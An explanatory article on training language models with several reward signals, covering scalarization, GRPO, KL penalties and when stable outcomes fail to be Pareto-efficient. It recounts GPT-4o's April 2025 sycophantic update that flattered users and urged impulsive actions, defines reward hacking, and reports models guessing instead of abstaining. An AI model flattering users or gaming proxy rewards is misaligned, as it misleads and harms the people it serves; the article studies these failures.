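# Training AI on several reward signals: when a stable outcome is not Pareto-efficient for the principal

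## What does it mean to train a model on several reward signals?

Developers usually finish training a chatbot or AI assistant with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Each rating is a reward signal. Many developers now use several signals because they want responses to have several qualities, such as being correct, short, safe and liked by users. They combine the signals into one number because the algorithm can only maximise one. Training sometimes settles on behaviour that earns a high number even though the model could have learned other behaviour that was better for the people it should serve.

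Something like this probably happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Offline evaluations on fixed test sets generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and launched the update anyway. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 28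 April OpenAI began a rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. This is the company's own early assessment, published a week after the launch. It did not include an ablation, which would compare versions trained with and without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs data, memory or anything else.

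Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In A/B tests, users preferred the version that became the update and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected but was overruled. Afterwards, staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. According to the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Those included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, so the April mixture of signals can hardly be the whole cause.

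### Principals, aims and proxies

The principal is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf a developer trains the model and for whom the model acts. Who that is isn't always obvious. For ChatGPT, it might be the individual user, users as a whole, or OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default cannot suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

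A principal normally has several aims. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot, which should answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty, respect the customer's time and keep to the company's tone. These aims conflict because a full explanation takes time to read and a very cautious bot turns away legitimate questions.

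Training has no direct access to any of these aims, so it uses reward signals that stand in for them, called proxies. The thumbs-up button, for example, is a proxy for whether a response did the user good. It is often a reasonable one, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people press the button at the end of a response, and the good or harm may come weeks later. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its update. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score on a proxy rises while the model does worse on a more reliable measure of what people want.

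### From human comparisons to a score

Some signals are simple checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one. Helpfulness and tone can't be checked this way, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on good responses that people have written. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred responses higher scores. Finally, the developer trains the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

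The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of one gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of two gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

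The formula uses only the gap between two responses' scores, so the reward model would fit equally well if it added ten points to every response to one prompt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response with a score of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a score of 2 on another. The scores also have no upper limit. These properties do little harm when the reward model is the only signal, but they make it awkward to add its score to a test result that is always 0 or 1, because the two numbers do not share a unit.

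### One score for each quality

A comparison between two responses records which one was preferred, but not why. A multi-objective reward model gives a separate score for each quality. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, is an early and unusually well-documented example. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the final dataset contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model with five outputs to predict the five ratings by minimising the squared error.

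Training required a single number, so they used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose these weights because the resulting sum best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The weights may therefore not match how much coherence a principal would give up for more correctness. Helpfulness and correctness also have a correlation of 0.94 in the data, so the two largest weights fall on nearly the same quality.

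Giving a signal the largest weight does not guarantee a better score on a related test. Correctness had the largest weight in this sum, but after reinforcement learning on the sum, the Nvidia team's model scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness (0.563, down from 0.603). The team suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test. The model improved slightly on MT Bench, a test of conversation (from 7.96 to 8.13).

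Fixed weights seem crude for a model that answers every kind of question. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 objectives and uses a small extra network to set their weights based on the prompt. This is meant to make safety count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with algebra. They also found that scores on most of the objectives rose with verbosity, so any positive weights would have rewarded long answers. To correct this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, just large enough that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity.

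More recent designs keep the separate scores but change how they relate to an overall score. Ratings of individual attributes are scarce and comparisons are plentiful, so in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on both, with one output for the overall preference and others for the attributes. With the same attribute data, their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares several architectures for models that handle images as well as text. In one, separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness feed a small final network, which learns the weighted score.

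### What developers combine, and how

Turning several reward signals into the single number that training maximises is called scalarization. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Here r1 to rK are the K signals and w1 to wK are their weights. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes keeping the weights fixed throughout training as common practice, and points to a problem it calls "profile aliasing", in which very different responses can get the same total. With a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 0.25 each on format and brevity, a correct answer that is long and badly formatted scores 0.5, and so does a wrong answer that is short and well formatted.

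The mix of rewards varies with the task. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began with only rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated). They left reward models out of this phase to prevent reward hacking, and added them later for helpfulness and safety. Mistral's Magistral has similar rewards for formatting, correctness and language consistency. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe correctness and reasoning efficiency as a typical pairing. They call correctness the primary signal because it concerns the main task, and efficiency an auxiliary signal because it concerns a secondary quality.

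Length is a recurring concern. *Rufus-Air* (2026) applies a penalty to the raw reward-model score that grows linearly with excess length, but only when that score is positive. Negative scores stay unchanged.

Reward signals can be combined without a weighted sum. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model whose main reward signal is a check on whether a response meets verifiable instructions. Some responses passed this check but were still poor, so the developers also set a threshold for each prompt, equal to the average reward-model score of eight answers from a much larger model. They penalised responses that passed the check but scored below the threshold.

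*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses different reward signals for different prompts instead of adding them up on each one. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following, other models verify answers in science and mathematics, a reward model with a built-in length control scores responses to open-ended requests, and a model with a written rubric grades research reports. Training adjusts a single set of model parameters to maximise the average reward over all the prompts, so the share of each kind of prompt in the training data acts as a weight on its signal.

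### The KL penalty

The number R is not quite what training maximises. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and in standard RLHF the objective is

average R − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows without limit as the policy moves towards responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

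With this penalty, training run to completion would give each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β). Suppose that a model starts by giving a flattering answer 10 per cent of the time and a plain one 90 per cent, and that the combined reward is one point higher for flattery. With β = 1, flattery rises to about 23 per cent. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99.9 per cent. Both are stable outcomes, meaning policies that further training on the same objective no longer changes. The penalty limits how far a flawed reward can move the model, but because it measures distance from the starting point, it limits good changes as much as bad ones. Several developers have dropped it, including those of Magistral and the open model OLMo 3.

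### How GRPO uses the number

Much recent work uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each receives a reward R. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and every token (word fragment) in the response gets the same push. A clipping rule limits the size of each step.

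For example, suppose each of four responses is scored 0 or 1 for correctness and for brevity, and each has a different combination of scores. If R = correctness + 0.5 × brevity, the mean of R is 0.75 and its standard deviation is about 0.56.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
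| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.34 |

This is the order the developer wanted. But the advantage only measures how a response compares with the others in its group. If all four answers are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones get +1, more than the correct long answer received above. This is one way training can drift towards the easier signal. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Dividing by σ is also optional. OLMo 3's training omits it to avoid amplifying small differences on questions that are too easy or too hard.

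### Domination and the Pareto front

To judge where training ends up, we need a way to compare outcomes on several aims without first deciding how much each aim is worth. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. Here are four policies the same model could have learned, with marks out of ten for how well each meets two of the principal's aims.

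| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 9 |

B dominates C. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so they form the Pareto front, and the best of the three depends on the principal. With equal weights, B has the highest total, 6.5. A principal who cares four times as much about accuracy as about brevity should prefer A, which scores 7.8 against 6.2 for B. If training produced B for this principal, the trade-off would be wrong, and changing the weights would fix it.

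C fails in a different way, because B beats it on both aims and so no positive weights on these marks would make C the best choice. Training can still end at C because it uses the signals rather than the marks. Suppose the reward model scores C's wrong answers highly because they sound confident, so that C gets 9 on both signals while the other policies get the marks in the table. C is then the only Pareto-efficient policy on the signals, and every choice of positive weights selects it, though B still beats it on both of the principal's aims. Whether a policy is Pareto-efficient therefore depends on which scores are used.

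On the public evidence, the April version of GPT-4o looks more like B than C. It was one of a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and users preferred it in A/B tests, so it was presumably better than its predecessor at something OpenAI wanted, and worse on honesty towards users. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published scores for the two versions on each of its aims, and users' preferences in A/B tests are only a proxy for those aims.

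## Can training settle on an outcome that is worse for the principal on every count?

Training can settle on such an outcome for several reasons. In the last table, a faulty reward model made Policy C look best under any positive weights. A developer can also end up with a dominated outcome by giving a signal no weight, or because training stops before it has found the best policy. Changing the weights fixes only some of these problems.

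It helps to separate four things that someone might mean by calling the result of training good:

- It is stable.
- It is Pareto-efficient on the signals.
- It is Pareto-efficient on the principal's aims.
- It is the best available policy for the principal, with the balance between the aims that the principal would choose.

The best policy for the principal is Pareto-efficient on the aims if the principal would always like more of each. Apart from this, a policy that is stable, Pareto-efficient or best for the principal need not have either of the other two properties.

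### Three outcomes

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and policies X, Y and Z always give the first, second and third response respectively.

| Outcome | Aim 1 | Aim 2 | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Z has the highest score on both signals, so training selects it under every positive weighting. With equal weights, Z scores 0.85, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.4. With 99 per cent of the weight on Signal 1, Z still scores higher than X, at 0.80 against 0.60. Z is therefore stable and Pareto-efficient on the signals. But X is better than Z on both aims, by 0.3 and 0.2, and the developer cannot reach X by changing the weights.

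Nothing dominates Y, because it has the highest score on Aim 1, but it may be the wrong trade-off. If the principal puts a weight of w on Aim 1 and 1 − w on Aim 2, X is worth 0.7 + 0.1w and Y is worth 0.4 + 0.5w, so Y is better only if w is above 0.75.

An efficient outcome can also be worse for a particular principal than a dominated one. With w = 0.1, Y is worth 0.45 and Z is worth 0.5, so this principal prefers Z to Y, though X, at 0.71, is better than either. Because Z is dominated, we know the developer has missed an improvement that required no trade-off, but we learn little about how bad Z is.

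A stable outcome can be inefficient even on the signals. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equally often, R is the average of the two signals, and training uses the KL penalty with β = 0.1. The formula from the previous section then gives Z about 96 per cent of the time, X 3 per cent and Y 1 per cent. Further training would not change these shares, but a policy that always gave Z would score higher on both signals. In this example the penalty helps the principal a little, because the few remaining X and Y responses raise the averages on the aims from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.513, 0.505).

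### Why the true aims would be safe

If developers could put the principal's aims directly into the weighted sum, training could not produce Z. Let J1(π) to JK(π) be the average scores of a policy π on the K aims, and let the weights w1 to wK all be positive. Suppose that training finds the policy π* with the highest possible value of

w1 J1(π) + w2 J2(π) + ... + wK JK(π)

Suppose that some available policy π′ dominates π*. Then π′ scores at least as high as π* on every aim and strictly higher on at least one. Because every weight is positive, π′ also has a higher weighted sum than π*. This contradicts the assumption that π* has the highest sum, so no available policy dominates π*.

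The proof holds for any positive weights. If they are badly chosen, the principal gets the wrong trade-off, but never a dominated outcome. The proof also doesn't depend on the shape of the Pareto front or on adding the aims up. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the same argument for every strictly increasing scalarization, meaning any rule for combining the aims under which a gain on one aim with no loss on the others raises the combined score.

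The proof works only if the sum contains the aims themselves, every weight is positive, and training finds the best available policy. Real training can fail to meet any of these conditions.

### When the signals differ from the aims

A signal can differ from its aim without doing much harm. If Signal 1 were ten times Aim 1, or its square, each outcome would still dominate the same others, and only the trade-off would shift. The problem arises when a signal changes the order of the outcomes. In the table, Signal 1 completely reverses the order of Aim 1, and Signal 2 swaps X and Z.

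Averaging can also make a signal rank policies wrongly, even when the signal ranks every pair of responses correctly. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5 on an aim and another scores 0 half of the time and 0.9 the other half. The steady policy has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.45. But if the signal is the square of each response's score, the erratic policy has the higher average signal, about 0.41 against 0.25.

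One accurate signal makes the weights useful again. Suppose that Signal 2 measured Aim 2 exactly, so that on the two signals X scored (0.6, 0.7), Y scored (0.5, 0.4) and Z scored (0.8, 0.5). Training would then select Z only if Signal 1 had more than half of the weight, and would otherwise select X. The developer would also see that the signals conflict, and might experiment with the weights. In the original table the signals do not conflict, because Z scores best on both.

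### When a weight is zero

If a weight is zero, the proof fails because a strict gain on that objective adds nothing to the sum. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example that includes two actions with scores of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) on two objectives. If all the weight is on the first objective, the actions tie at 0.8 and training might settle on either, even though (0.8, 0.7) is as good on the first objective and much better on the second.

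The worse action is still weakly Pareto-efficient, meaning no alternative is strictly better on every objective. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for policies that can randomise, positive weights produce exactly the Pareto-efficient policies, while weights that may include zeros produce exactly the weakly efficient ones. So a zero weight alone can lead to an outcome that is worse on some objectives and better on none, but not to one that is worse on every objective. The same is true of an objective that no signal measures.

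In theory, even a tiny positive weight solves this problem. With a weight of 0.001 on the second objective, (0.8, 0.7) scores 0.0005 higher. In practice, a difference that small can easily get lost if the other signals vary a lot between responses.

### When training stops too early

Training does not compare all available policies. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters, each in a direction that seems to improve the objective, and it stops making progress where no such direction exists. With several objectives, the usual stopping point is a Pareto-stationary one. Formally, there must be weights c1 to cK, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

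c1 ∇J1 + c2 ∇J2 + ... + cK ∇JK = 0

Here ∇Ji is the gradient of objective i, the direction in parameter space in which that objective rises fastest. If this equation holds, then to a first approximation no small step improves every objective at once.

Pareto-efficient policies meet this condition, but so do many others. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. As θ increases, the scores on both aims rise to a small peak of 0.3, fall, and then rise to a peak of 0.9. At the small peak both gradients are zero, so the equation holds for any choice of c. No sequence of small improvements leads from there to the higher peak, which is three times as good on both aims.

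The equation also holds if just one objective has a zero gradient, because c can put all its weight on that objective. Another objective might still improve a lot without making the first worse.

Something similar happens on a plateau. Suppose a model almost always gives a bad response to a prompt, but once in 20,000 tries gives one that is better on every signal. With groups of 64 responses, as in the original GRPO experiments, the better response appears in about one group in 310. In all the other groups, the rewards are equal and provide no learning signal. This is not a stationary point, because the expected gradient is tiny rather than zero, but a developer with a limited budget may not notice the difference.

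*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) gives a guarantee for its method, PAMA, that should be read with these examples in mind. PAMA builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which computes a gradient for each objective and finds the weighted average of them that is closest to zero. If that average is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point; otherwise, the average gives a direction that improves every objective. Comparing full gradients takes a great deal of compute for a model with billions of parameters, so PAMA works with the advantages instead. It sets negative advantages to zero and takes the weighted average of the rest that is closest to zero, which is the smallest one.

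He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, assuming that the loss is smooth, the learning rate is small enough and the rewards are bounded. Their abstract describes this as a point "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other", but that defines Pareto efficiency, which the theorem does not establish. None of the assumptions excludes the small peak in the example above. The main text is more careful and calls stationarity a necessary condition for efficiency. PAMA's formula could also make it stop too soon. If every response already passes a format check, the advantage for format is zero, so the smallest advantage is zero and the update vanishes, even if correctness could still improve.

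PAMA did well in the experiments, however. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. Over eight trials, PAMA scored higher on both signals than training with a fixed weighted sum. By the proof above, no policy can dominate the maximum of a positively weighted sum, so the fixed-weight runs must have stopped short of their maximum, unless a KL penalty held them back. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with fixed weights increased length but barely improved humour, the other signal. Stopping short of the maximum is therefore a problem in practice too. These results measure only the signals, and few principals want film reviews to be as long as possible.

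Clearer evidence comes from simulations in which the reward signals are the same as the principal's aims. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms that train one policy to serve many different preferences, using a simulated city with limited resources. In some problems, an objective gave no reward until the city had produced more than five units of something. Agents often made a few units and stopped, which used up resources for no reward. The researchers also measured the share of a trained policy's solutions that were not dominated by its other solutions. For one algorithm, Pareto Set Learning, this share was 16, 9 and 22 per cent on three problems with five objectives, so roughly four in five or more of its solutions were worse than something the same policy did when given different preferences.

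### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

A common criticism of weighted sums is that they cannot reach every efficient outcome, even with perfect signals and perfect training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", and use this to argue for changing the weights during training. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) also say in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums are limited to the convex regions of the front.

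The geometry behind the criticism is correct. Each outcome can be drawn as a point on a graph with one aim on each axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. That point can be where the Pareto front bulges outwards, but not inside a dent.

For example, suppose a model can give a thorough answer that scores (1, 0) on accuracy and brevity, a terse answer that scores (0, 1), or a middling answer that scores (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the middling answer never has the highest sum.

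But a policy can also randomise. If the model gives the thorough answer half the time and the terse one the other half, it averages (0.5, 0.5). This dominates (0.4, 0.4), so the outcome that the weighted sum missed was not efficient.

This works in general. For a single prompt, a policy's average score on aim i is

Ji(π) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × ri(y)

where π(y) is the probability of response y and ri(y) is its score. Take any two policies and use the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The result is another policy, and its average on each aim is p times the first policy's average plus 1 − p times the second's. So if two points are attainable, every point on the line between them is too. This makes the set of attainable averages convex, which means that its front has no dents, and for every efficient point there are weights that make it a maximum.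 The same reasoning holds for averages over many prompts.

Tasks with many steps are harder to analyse, but the conclusion still holds. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the attainable averages form a convex set for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They reject the long-standing belief that weighted sums are too weak to find all the efficient policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, add that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and that each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Even *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one of the two works that Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for their claim, supports this conclusion. In its example, the rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and a policy can dominate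 the third option by mixing the first two or alternating between them. The survey concludes that, if policies may randomise, mixing the policies that weighted sums find is enough to build the whole front.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that the relationship between a language model's parameters and its objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex. That is true, but it concerns how training moves through the parameters, not the shape of the front. A non-convex relationship creates small peaks where training can get stuck, whatever the weights. The same confusion may affect *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026), which reports irregular results from linear scalarization in a language-model alignment task and attributes them to the non-convexity of neural networks. If that explanation is right, the remedy is better optimisation, and combining the signals differently might not help.

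Ambadkar and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Standard practice combines the objectives and then limits the size of the update. Their method limits the update for each objective separately, then combines the results with linear weights. In their tests on simulated control tasks, the gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, and combining the signals early cancelled 60 to 65 per cent of the advantage signal. Their method found better Pareto fronts than earlier methods, and they conclude that optimisation bottlenecks play a significant role. The evidence is imperfect because limiting each update separately makes the method partly non-linear.

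### Where the criticism survives

A more practical weakness of weighted sums is that they are hard to steer. In the example, any weight on accuracy above 0.5 produces only thorough answers, and any weight below 0.5 produces only terse ones. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two has the same sum, so training could end up at any of them, and a principal who wants (0.5, 0.5) cannot reliably get it. Lu, Herman and Yu think that this difficulty, along with most algorithms' tendency to produce deterministic policies, explains why weighted sums look worse in experiments than in theory. The principal gets the wrong trade-off here, but the outcome is not dominated.

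Their solution is to reward the policy for staying somewhat random, which rounds off the front so that each set of weights has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the weights. The KL penalty has the same effect. Suppose the starting model gives thorough and terse answers equally often and the weight on accuracy is 0.55. After training, 73 per cent of answers are thorough with β = 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent with β = 0.01. Developers who drop the penalty therefore lose some control over the trade-off.

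The original criticism holds if the policy cannot randomise. Many systems can be set to always give the most likely response, and then the middling answer is Pareto-efficient but no choice of weights will lead training to it. Sometimes randomising is possible but unacceptable. The 2014 survey gives the example of medical treatment, where choosing at random may be inappropriate. A limited network might also be able to represent two policies but not a mixture of them, which would leave a concave region in the Pareto front.

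It also holds if the principal needs both qualities in the same response. Half of the answers in the mixture are accurate but far too long, and the other half are brief but wrong. If each user sees one answer, no user gets the average of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the value of a response is the smaller of its two scores. Every thorough or terse answer is then worth 0, and so is any mixture of them, while the middling answer is worth 0.4. The middling answer is the best choice, but no weights on accuracy and brevity will select it.

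Researchers distinguish these cases by the order of the calculation. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the scalarised expected return averages each aim first and then applies the principal's utility function, while the expected scalarised return applies the function to each run and then averages. With the smaller-score rule, the mixture is worth 0.5 in the first calculation and 0 in the second. The two calculations always agree if the utility function is a weighted sum. In the guide's example, the first calculation suits a daily commuter who might accept being late sometimes if the early days make up for it, and the second suits one who must be on time every day.

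Whether rewards are averaged before or after they are combined matters outside toy examples. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task in which choosing at random between two policies, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, beat a third, deterministic policy on the average of both rewards. It notes that the deterministic policy might still be preferable because it is more consistent. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) finds that most published algorithms average first or use linear weights, and that combining rewards nonlinearly before averaging is understudied.

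For a model that writes a single response, this is fairly easy to fix, at least in principle. The reward R can be any function of the response's scores, so the developer can use the smaller score as the reward, and ordinary training will maximise its average. The developer is then aiming for both qualities together, so an outcome can be dominated on the separate averages without anything having gone wrong.

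### Tchebycheff scalarization

The best-known alternative to a weighted sum is Tchebycheff scalarization. It starts from an ideal point, which contains the best value that any policy achieves on each objective, and asks how far a policy falls short of it. The aim is to minimise

the largest of λ1 (z1 − J1), λ2 (z2 − J2), ..., λK (zK − JK)

where zi is the best achievable value of objective i and λi is its weight. In practice zi is often set slightly higher than the best value. A weighted sum lets a large gain on one objective make up for a large loss on another. Tchebycheff scalarization looks only at the worst weighted shortfall.

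In the example with three answers, the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights of 0.5, the thorough and terse answers each have a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5 and the middling answer has one of 0.3, so the middling answer is best if the policy must be deterministic. If the policy can randomise, the even mixture does better, at 0.25. The weights also give much finer control. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, the best mixture averages (0.7, 0.3), whereas maximising a weighted sum would give (1, 0). This control is the main reason Qiu and colleagues favour minimising the worst shortfall.

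If the developer applies the formula to each response before averaging, the mixture's value is 0.5, because every answer in it has a shortfall of 0.5. The middling answer is then the best choice, with a value of 0.3. So the developer still has to decide whether the principal cares about averages or about individual responses.

The method can also tie an outcome with one that dominates it. With equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), outcomes scoring (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) both have a worst weighted shortfall of 0.3, although the second dominates the first. Qiu and colleagues prove that a solution must be Pareto-efficient if it is the only one for its weights, but that tied solutions are guaranteed only to be weakly efficient. The usual remedy is to add a tiny multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the better outcome.

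Training on the largest of several quantities is also difficult, because the objective that matters can change abruptly from one step to the next. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into a kind of game between two parts of an algorithm. One part shifts weight towards the objective with the largest shortfall, while the other improves the policy under the current weights. The weights therefore change throughout training, as they do in dynamic reward weighting. The algorithm works only for policies that can randomise. Qiu and colleagues left open how to train deterministic policies efficiently, the case in which Tchebycheff scalarization can reach outcomes that a weighted sum cannot.

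The advantage also depends on a trade-off between the objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Tchebycheff scalarization to search for better agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it carry out tasks. On one of its benchmarks, the Pareto front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. The method still helped guide the search by rejecting changes that improved one objective but worsened the other.

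Tchebycheff scalarization does not stop training from getting stuck either. Jiang and colleagues found a smoothed version more robust than weighted sums on dented fronts, but it still struggled when the front was also broken into separate pieces. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine the Tchebycheff formula with a standard reinforcement learning method, but they aim for a range of Pareto-stationary points, not efficient ones. By comparison, according to *SURF* (2026), MGDA and similar methods typically return only one stationary solution per run, and the developer's preferences do not determine which one.

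Tchebycheff scalarization does not fix the problem when the signals are faulty. In the table of X, Y and Z, the best achievable scores on the two signals are 0.8 and 0.9, and Z has both. Its shortfall is zero, so the method selects Z for any positive weights, as a weighted sum does.

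## What happens to the aims that no reward signal covers?

In the previous section's example of a zero weight, two actions tied on the rewarded objective, and training might have settled on the worse one by chance. Usually, though, serving one aim leaves less room for another, because both depend on the same few hundred words, the same computing time or the same decision. Training then favours giving up the aims that earn no reward.

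When no reward signal covers admitting uncertainty, models tend to guess instead. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes tests in which frontier models received explicit instructions about abstaining and warnings of severe penalties for mistakes. Even where abstaining was mathematically the better choice, they typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and had error rates above 10 per cent. The researchers attribute this to thousands of training steps that favoured any answer over none, and doubt that prompts can undo the habit.

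### Paying for part of a job

Economists have studied this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Critics favored a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several parts, incentive pay makes people work harder and also changes how they divide their attention among those parts.

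In their model, an agent (here the teacher) divides effort between tasks. The principal cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of some of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measured unit. If the measure covers basic skills (task 1) and nothing covers higher-order thinking (task 2), the best rate is

α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the benefits to the principal of slightly more effort on tasks 1 and 2, r is how much the agent dislikes risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. C11, C12 and C22 are second derivatives of the agent's cost of effort. For each extra unit of effort the agent puts into task 1, it puts C12/C22 fewer units into task 2.

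Suppose the agent is risk-neutral, so the denominator is 1, and that B1 and B2 are both 1. If task 2 loses half a unit for each unit that task 1 gains, the best rate is 0.5. If task 2 loses 1.2 units instead, the best rate is −0.2, and the principal should penalise higher test scores even though the scores are valuable in themselves.

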